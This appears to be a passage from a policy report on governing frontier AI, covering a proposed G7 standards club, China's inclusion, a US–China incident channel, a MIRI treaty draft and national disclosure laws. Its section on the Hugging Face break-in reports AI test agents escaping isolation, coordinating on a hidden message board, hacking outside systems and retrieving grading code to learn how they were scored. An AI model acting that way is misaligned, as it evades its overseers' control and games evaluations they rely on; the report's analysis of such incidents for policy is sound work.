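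Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, was warier, warning in POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) that American companies could become unassailable abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them". Mensch has a commercial interest here, as do the Americans. Still, joining a club whose leading member writes the tests and can also switch off the models requires a lot of trust. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, seems to have been more comfortable with the idea. According to OpenAI, as reported in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney once chaired.

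Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, answered the companies in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Wheeler would accept their offer with two changes. Government and civil society must take part in writing the standards, and the standards must be enforceable, because voluntary compliance makes them only a suggestion. Wheeler's precedents come from finance. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk a blacklist. National regulators enforce the capital rules that the Basel Committee writes for banks. (Wheeler credits the G7 with creating that committee after 2008, but central bankers founded it in 1974. The post-crisis part is its Basel III rules.)

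These precedents are the best evidence in the debate that a small group can produce enforceable standards. But Wheeler mainly wants to regulate how companies treat competitors and customers, such as whether they give application developers fair access to computing power. Bank capital is also much easier to measure than a model's ability to attack a railway, because it appears in accounts that auditors already know how to check. The Network's institutes are still working out how to measure what models can do.

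The lunch produced no binding commitments, but according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, the leaders agreed to share data, support impartial evaluations and develop common standards for assessing models. President Emmanuel Macron of France promised a platform on which democracies would define standards. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still discussing an international safety organisation with G7 counterparts in September. The club was still a proposal when the digital ministers met online on 20 October, four months after Évian. They issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI, and 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that a high-level expert group was one option.

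### Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

The fullest argument for putting democracies first comes from one of these companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published a month before the summit, argues that the political system in which the most capable AI is built will shape the rules for its use. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship, surveillance and hacking. Repressive governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI could remove that limit.

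Anthropic also argues that a large American lead would improve safety. If Chinese and American developers are close in capability, both will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to impose rules that might slow their own side. Anthropic therefore wants the United States to tighten its chip controls and stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models by harvesting their outputs. It estimates that these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would give democracies time to set rules and the United States more leverage to bring China into an agreement. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but thinks they will go best when the American lead is large.

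The company supports this with evidence about Chinese safety practice. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. CAISI found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing refusals, compared with 8% for American reference models. Gaps this large are also a reason to want Chinese developers under a testing duty as soon as possible, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for a bigger lead.

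Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrain, which is a reason to discount its confidence somewhat. Its argument also depends on how American developers use a lead over China, which gives them time for safety only if they don't spend it racing each other. The plan also gives Beijing a poor reason to cooperate. If Beijing expects to negotiate later from a weaker position, it may well decide to catch up first and reveal as little as possible in the meantime. Anthropic answers that American leverage would outweigh this reluctance, but that can't be tested in advance, and a mistake would be hard to undo.

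### The developer left outside

The obvious objection to any of these clubs is that it leaves out China, which builds about a third of the world's notable models. A duty that binds only members does nothing about a dangerous model built in China. It may even weaken the club's own rules, since every company inside can complain that its Chinese rivals are free to move faster.

Supporters can answer that most frontier computing power is inside the club, so rules for members alone would cover most of the largest training runs. The club's standards might also spread without a treaty. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* predicts an "AISI effect", in which other countries copy the institutes' standards because of their reputation, especially if members make them binding at home. Anthropic's lead would also help, because if China is a year or two behind,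 members will face each new danger first and can repair their water plants before a Chinese model with the same skill appears.

The club can also test some Chinese models without China's permission. Chinese companies often release open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. But testers can examine such a model only once it is public, when it is too late to recall it and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. They learn nothing about incidents inside the company or about stronger models it has not released. Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private, in which case outsiders will see less each year.

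These answers make it reasonable to start with the club, but China's absence is still harmful. Most supporters who take the objection seriously eventually look for a way to partly include China.

### Ways to admit China in part

Adan and colleagues propose three levels of membership for the Network. Core members, which have established testing institutes, would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. Associate members would be countries whose safety work is still young, or ones that core members hesitate to work with closely, and China could enter at this level. Observers would include companies, universities and other expert bodies. If governments did not want the Chinese state to join at any level, they could still admit Chinese scientists or research centres as observers. The hosts of the Bletchley summit did something similar when they invited Chinese officials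 to some meetings and not others.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* recommends running three models of standards work side by side. The Seoul signatories would handle the most sensitive questions, such as the threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous. The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories, would write standards that build mutual trust, such as plans for responding to an incident. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission would handle standards that need wide adoption, through a joint committee in which each country has an equal vote.

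| Route | Who enters from China | What they would see | What they would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate membership | The government | Selected shared resources; decision-making, without a vote | Active work in groups; information for the shared resources |
| Observer status | Research bodies or individual scientists | Selected resources; particular working groups | Expert advice and help with projects |
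| Standards among Seoul signatories | Nobody | Finished standards, which members might later submit to ISO | Nothing |
| Standards between the US and China | The government or a body it chooses | Drafts and the other side's positions | Whatever the two sides agree; voluntary unless national law adopts it |
| Standards through ISO | China's national standards body | All committee drafts, with an equal vote | Technical contributions; adoption is voluntary |

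The right-hand column contains little because none of these routes would require a Chinese developer to report a dangerous test result or let anyone test a model before release. An observer from Tsinghua could give excellent advice on test design but still have no authority over DeepSeek. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, another candidate, sits under a government ministry and runs its own model evaluations, so it could probably offer more.

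Light duties may be sensible at first. Adan and colleagues suggest including Chinese institutions on a trial basis in projects with a fixed end date, so that a failure does little harm and members learn something before their next decision. For example, a joint project on how to define and report an AI incident would reveal few secrets.

In the tiered scheme, a country can remain an associate for geopolitical reasons even if its testing is excellent. Nothing it does would entitle it to promotion, so the scheme in effect brings back the values condition. A staged club based on duties would need to publish the steps in advance. A state might first require its developers to report incidents, and receive the members' testing methods in return. Next, it could share its own test results and get comparable results back. It would then earn a vote by having outsiders test its models before release.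 The existing members would have to meet the same terms, and at present the United States only invites its developers to give the government early access.

Each step also has to bring a reward that makes it worth taking. The American companies most often mention access to frontier models and chips, but under either Amodei's proposal or Lehane's version of the forum, China could obey every rule and receive neither. To persuade China to take further steps, a club would have to offer one of these or find out what else Beijing would accept in exchange for letting outsiders test its models.

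## The case for an agreement between the United States and China first

Some supporters of binding rules want the United States and China to reach an agreement first, even a modest one, and to bring in other countries later.

Together, the United States and China have most of the known computing power and build most of the notable models, so an agreement that bound only these two countries would cover most of the developers a worldwide treaty would target.

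A wider treaty that left out either the United States or China would have the same gap as a club without China. The other members couldn't close that gap through the UN Security Council, because both countries have a veto there.

### Why neither wants to slow down alone

Each government has suspected that talk of safety is a trick to slow it down. President Trump dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity's existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of fearmongering to help the United States. Amodei had argued in September that strict regulation of frontier AI would require the two countries to cooperate, but had also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

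A simple model from game theory helps to explain what an agreement could do about this. Suppose each government can either restrain its developers or let them race, and that it values the four possible outcomes as follows:

- *R*: both sides restrain their developers.
- *T*: it races while the other side holds back.
- *P*: both race.
- *S*: it holds back alone.

Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance that the other side will hold back. Restraint is the better choice when

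pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

If R is greater than T and P is greater than S, this means that

p > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

With values of 10 for R, 8 for T, 4 for P and 0 for S, a government does better by slowing down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other side will too. Inspections can help by raising this probability, *p*. But if a government would rather win the race than have both sides slow down, T is greater than R, and even certainty that the other side will slow down is not enough, so an agreement has to reduce the payoff from racing.

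The two governments are probably closer to the first situation on accidents and to the second on capabilities, so accidents were a sensible place to start. If a group of AI agents gets loose, a misunderstanding about who sent it could hurt both countries. On capabilities, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the negotiation with Beijing, said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

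### What the two governments agreed in September

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and afterwards told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

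The leaders approved a version of this during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. Both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Each government published its own account, with three sentences on AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh of eight items.

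According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference in wording matters little in practice, but it is a reason for caution about other agreements that only one side has announced.

The US government also set a limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

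### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the American plans more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (Lawder and Freifeld, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that either nation could use the channel to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. Bessent did not give a start date or explain how officials would handle the alerts (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*).

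*U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's report on the same speech, mentions the dialogue and its purpose but leaves out the channel and the exchange on testing. Omitting the channel may mean little, because Beijing had already endorsed it in September. The evidence for the exchange on testing, however, is Bessent's own statement. The exchange would also fall well short of evaluation access, because officials can compare testing methods without either side getting access to the other's models.

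Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It is unclear whether this meeting served as the November exchange on AI or officials met separately.

The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. In the same interview he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which would exclude smaller ones, such as a single drone strike. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

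| Subject | Announced by both governments | Stated by American officials only | Undefined in the published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | An exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next one due in November | Sharing of best practices for testing models before release | Who takes part and whether they publish anything |
| Incident channel | A commitment to set one up | Prompt alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models | The threshold, deadline and content of an alert; who staffs the channel; how the recipient must respond |
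| Military matters | Work on a memorandum about crisis communication | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Which decisions count |

### Would the Hugging Face break-in have required an alert?

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these gaps matter. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

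On 19 July, five of the agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to a company account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

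The incident channel did not exist in July, and the terms published since would not have required Washington to use it. The two governments have promised to create a channel, and Bessent described it as something either nation *can* use.

Even if the governments did treat alerts as a duty, whether this incident qualified would depend on which of Bessent's descriptions they followed. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and officials could have argued that a break-in at a private company like Hugging Face was a matter for the police. In November he spoke of serious incidents involving a nation's own models, and an attack by hundreds of escaped agents would surely count. China would have had a practical reason to want the warning, because Chinese developers publish many of their open-weight models on Hugging Face.

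The timing is harder to settle. "Promptly" could mean soon after any of these moments:

- the agents start using the message board;
- they enter Hugging Face's systems;
- someone at OpenAI notices;
- OpenAI tells the US government.

A deadline that ran from the last of these would be the easiest for Washington to meet, but a company could then delay an international warning by keeping quiet. The published terms don't oblige developers to tell their governments anything, and Lim and Kok list private-sector involvement among the missing elements.

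A first message could be short. Its most valuable line would probably be that the attack came from a company's test and that the US government had not ordered it. Otherwise, if the agents had entered a Chinese network, Beijing might have taken them for an American cyberattack. Chinese officials would also want to know whether the agents were still running, which systems they had reached and how to recognise them. A later message could describe the software flaws the agents had exploited. This would help Chinese companies repair their systems, but it could also help Chinese hackers attack American ones, so Washington might well withhold those details.

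It is also unclear who in Beijing would receive the alert and what they would have to do in return. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. In Sun's view, such a mechanism requires only that the two sides recognise a shared vulnerability, so they could set it up before they trust each other.

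Governments have written terms like these before. In a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon had to make every effort to render it harmless. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the United States and China have both joined, requires reports to include the accident's time, place, nature and likely cause.

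An AI version might require a government to send an alert within 24 hours of learning that a model developed in its country had escaped its operators' control and entered someone else's systems. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly have met that test. The rule would be harder to apply if criminals in a third country set loose a Chinese open-weight model, because the Chinese government might not know it had happened.

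### The treaty that MIRI researchers drafted

Some researchers think far more than a channel is needed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would move in stages from voluntary disclosure to verified limits.

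The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly twenty times the ceiling. People could keep using existing models that are safe, but companies could not train larger successors. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify.

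Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be housed in a facility that the coalition monitors. A technical body would track the chips and check how their owners used them, and a council of member governments would oversee it. Other states could join by accepting the same limits and inspections, while those that stayed out would face restrictions on their chip supply.

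Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the limits less effective. If developers learn to get more from each operation, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations will permit more capable models every year. The ban on research is therefore central to the design, but it may be the hardest part to enforce, because a promising idea about training can be written down in a notebook.

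In the model above, inspections would raise *p*, each side's confidence in the other. But the proposal also depends on the claim that T, the value of winning the race, is very low because whoever builds superintelligence first is likely to lose control of it. A government that believed this would have good reason to sign, but the present American administration does not appear to believe it. An alert channel that either side may use or ignore is close to the voluntary disclosure with which the proposal begins, but the September texts contain no plan for going further.

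### Countries outside the talks

An agreement between two governments may neglect everyone else. If the agents had broken into a hospital network in Brazil, the United States could have used the channel to alert China, but the agreement would not have required either country to tell Brazil. A treaty like MIRI's would affect other countries much more directly, because they would have to admit inspectors under rules they did not write or risk losing access to chips.

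Supporters can point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, and other states then won stronger language on access to peaceful nuclear technology and on disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined. India refused because it objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and the rest, and it later built nuclear weapons. Two rivals can evidently write a first draft that most other states will accept, but it helped that those states could change the text and got something in return.

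The argument for starting with two countries assumes that they will later widen the agreement. With AI, the bigger doubt is whether they will do so at all, since Kratsios has said that the dialogue must not lead to global governance. China does support wider bodies, but those it has backed so far have not announced any duty to disclose risks. An agreement between the two might therefore never include other states. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would do little for the states that universal membership is meant to help.

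### If the wider relationship breaks down

The AI talks are one part of a relationship that also covers tariffs, rare earths, fentanyl and Iran. In September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military meetings and suspended talks on climate change in protest. An AI dialogue would be just as easy to suspend in a crisis, when each side would be most likely to mistake a runaway model for an attack.

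The talks have survived some friction. Bessent and He met less than two weeks after the American accusations about copied models. The Shenzhen summit went ahead three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug between the leaders. But both presidents wanted the relationship to go well that year, so the talks' survival is weak evidence about what would happen in a serious rupture.

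The United States and China could set up a channel for AI incident alerts that is separate from their diplomatic dialogue, so that officials keep answering alerts when their superiors have stopped meeting. They could do this without settling any of their larger disputes. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 worked this way. It had its own equipment and operators at both ends, and it stayed in service through the rest of the Cold War.

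Even with a permanent line between them, the two governments can share only what they know. Washington could have told Beijing about the Hugging Face break-in only after learning of it from OpenAI or someone else. National law governs whether a developer must report such an incident to its own government.

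## The case for national law instead of a binding international body

People who prefer national law to a binding international body disagree about much else. The Trump administration thinks global rules would slow innovation and weaken American control over AI. Others, including some policy researchers and AI executives, want binding rules but think only states with courts and regulators can enforce them.

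### Why the Trump administration rejects global rules

Trump addressed Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that he vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI because he did not want to destroy the technology's potential. He also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". ABC News' *Trump teases meeting with Putin and Xi, rejects AI regulation* (2026) reports that he objected to rules that would "control or stifle" frontier models, and that he has often insisted that current US laws go far enough.

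The United States already held this position in 2025, when a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2025) reported that it had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. The position leaves room for some cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence".

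The best argument for the administration's view is that AI changes quickly and a statute is easier to amend than a treaty. A rule for frontier models has to specify what to test and how much danger is too much, and good answers may be out of date within a year. Congress can amend a statute, if slowly, but amending a treaty takes the consent of other governments, some of which would be happy to see American companies held back. Even Amodei, who now wants strict regulation, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks.

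Supporters of the administration can also argue that a treaty imposing identical duties could, in practice, constrain the United States more than China. An American company that broke the rules would risk lawsuits, leaks to the press and hearings in Congress, while a Chinese company that did the same would be much harder to catch. This is a serious objection to a treaty that relies on honest reporting, but a weaker one to a treaty with inspections.

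These arguments against a binding international body are not reasons to oppose American rules for American companies, but the administration has resisted most of those too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the policy through several documents. A July 2025 plan recommended limiting AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules. In December 2025, an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override those laws. So the administration's alternative to a binding international body is mostly existing law plus voluntary arrangements with developers.

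### The argument from enforcement

Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that Congress should act first because international agreements "seem years away", though they would like the rules to be international eventually. They propose requiring a government licence for every frontier model. Approved independent auditors would examine the model against standards from a neutral technical agency. A completed audit would count as approved after a fixed time, as in American merger reviews. Serious violations could bring criminal as well as civil penalties.

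The main argument for relying on states is that they already have the powers needed to enforce a disclosure duty. Enforcement requires being able to demand a company's records, question its staff under oath, fine it and stop a release. National authorities can do these things once a legislature permits it. An international body would have to obtain the same powers from each member and would usually still depend on local courts.

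California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in shows the strength of this argument and some of its limits. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

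The court has yet to rule on these allegations, but it can order the company to produce evidence and change how it runs its tests, which neither the UN panel nor the Network could do. Still, even a government with courts can struggle to find out what happened at a company based in its own territory. California sued four months after the attack, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations.

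### What the laws require

The table lists the main disclosure duties in the European Union, California, New York and China. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the other rules already apply.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | By when | Penalty |
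|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Safety documentation and serious incidents; a summary of training data | The European Commission's AI Office and, for some incidents, national authorities; the public gets the training summary | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; incidents "without undue delay" | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
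| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for those with revenue over $500 million | A safety framework and a report on each new model; critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | The public for the framework and model reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; internal-use summaries normally every three months | Up to $1 million per violation, for the large developers |
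| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A safety framework; safety incidents | The public for the framework; a state office for incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| China's filing and labelling rules | Providers of public AI services that could sway opinion or mobilise people; labelling applies more widely | A security assessment and details of the algorithm; labels on AI-generated content | The Cyberspace Administration for filings; users and platforms for labels | Assessment before launch; algorithm filing within ten working days of launch; labels when the content appears | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

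CSIS compared nine frameworks, including American state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal from Anthropic, and found four common measures. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. Governments arrived at these measures without a treaty, which is good evidence for relying on national law. New York and Illinois have passed laws that resemble California's, and a foreign legislature could copy them too.

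The evidence on depth is less encouraging. CSIS also found that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies were already doing, while the most demanding ones failed. The laws still do more than confirm existing practice. Under SB 53, for example, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so the company can no longer quietly abandon a promise when a competitor gets ahead. But if the framework is weak, it contains few promises for the state to enforce.

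The maximum fines vary widely. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be $600 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of that turnover, which such a company might treat as a cost of doing business. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little record of how it will use this power. The amendment that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems left these developers' duties in place.

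The EU also has both binding and voluntary deadlines. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, while its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other harms. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025 and must satisfy the Commission another way.

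Legislators have been most hesitant about outside testing. According to CSIS, New York's first draft required it, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed text. California's legislators added a similar duty in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. Developers in both states need only disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring annual independent audits. The EU does not require routine outside evaluations, but the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint experts to test it.

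Chinese regulators have more control before launch than American ones, but their security assessments concentrate on what a service might say to the public. This includes content that threatens state power or "core socialist values", discriminates, or infringes people's rights. A chatbot could pass by answering political questions carefully and still be able to hack into a water-treatment plant. The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, help people recognise synthetic content but don't address a model's dangerous abilities.

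### How much would the laws have revealed about the break-in?

Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, although it is one of the best-documented cases of agents escaping control.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in apparently caused neither. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The category most likely to apply to the break-in covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

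California could argue that this category applies because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company. OpenAI could answer that breaking out of a test environment is different from deceiving its staff. The caption of the state's complaint cites much older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which avoids the difficulty.

The EU AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and the California Attorney General describes the agents as running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act did not cover them. The deadlines would also have helped little during the attack, because SB 53's 15 days start at discovery, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim. A disclosure law works better when it also requires companies to monitor their own systems.

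### Voluntary access and compulsory testing

Federal policy came close to a stricter approach in spring 2026. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws on its own, the White House considered a government review of the most capable models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only after they had been "proven safe", according to CSIS.

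Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, is much milder, with up to 30 days of voluntary early access and no licensing. According to Tanner and colleagues, officials use a classified process to decide which models the order covers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency take the lead, while the standards agency NIST is only consulted. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and critical infrastructure operators can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

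A company with the hypothetical water-plant model could take part in all of this and still release on schedule. If officials noticed during the 30 days that the model could also attack railway signals, the order would give them no power to stop the release. They would have to persuade the company or use another power, such as export controls. It is unclear whether the new framework will connect with the separate agreements under which CAISI tests models.

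Some of this process may need to stay secret, but secrecy makes it hard to tell whether voluntary access is really voluntary and whether officials treat all companies alike. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit watchdog sued in September for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

Amodei describes the order as an incremental step and asks for something closer to aviation regulation. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Companies would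 also have to report incidents promptly.

In the water-plant case, the company could no longer refuse testers or ignore their findings, though the testers might still miss the railway signals. Amodei would confine the government's power to the four listed risks and add protections against political favouritism. These limits matter because an official who can block a model can also favour a friendly company. Anthropic could probably afford testing more easily than a smaller rival, though a high computing threshold would exempt most small developers.

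### Will Congress override the states?

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law overriding state laws on frontier AI, but two serious drafts have appeared. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released one of them, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on AI development for three years and move the main ideas of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also reports that all three state laws could lose their force.

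A federal law could strengthen disclosure if it kept the duties that states impose and added to them. The House draft would require outside audits, which California and New York both dropped. But if federal enforcement proved weak, the states would no longer have the power to respond. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It wanted Congress to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies somewhat stronger powers.

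A Senate draft went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft resembles Amodei's plan more than Trump's order. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump could veto a bill, so any new duty would probably need his support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

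### How a market can bind a foreign developer

A government doesn't need a treaty to regulate a foreign company that wants to sell to its citizens. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Most providers from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there, so that the AI Office has someone to contact. If a provider breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it and, in serious cases, order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

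How well the threat works depends on how much of its revenue a company earns in Europe. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide revenue. For a developer that earns 20% of its revenue in Europe, this equals 15% of a year's European sales, which is painful but seldom a reason to leave. For one that earns 1% there, it equals three years of European sales. That developer may prefer to leave, and if it has no offices or assets in Europe, the Commission may find the fine hard to collect.

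Rules for a large market can also change what companies do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". A company that must meet strict European standards may apply them everywhere because making separate versions of a product costs more. This should work fairly well for testing, since the company can use the results of one test in every country. It works less well for disclosure, because a company that knows of a danger affecting every country may still report it only to the EU's AI Office.

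California has a different advantage because several leading developers have their headquarters there, which lets state officials reach their executives, staff and records directly. A company can withdraw a model from Europe much more easily than it can move its laboratory out of San Francisco. But California has no comparable power over a developer based in Hangzhou.

In January 2025, Italy had some success enforcing data protection law against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When the Italian data protection authority asked how it handled personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models from other sites and run them on their own machines. Enforcement under the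 AI Act would have similar limits.

### Where national law stops

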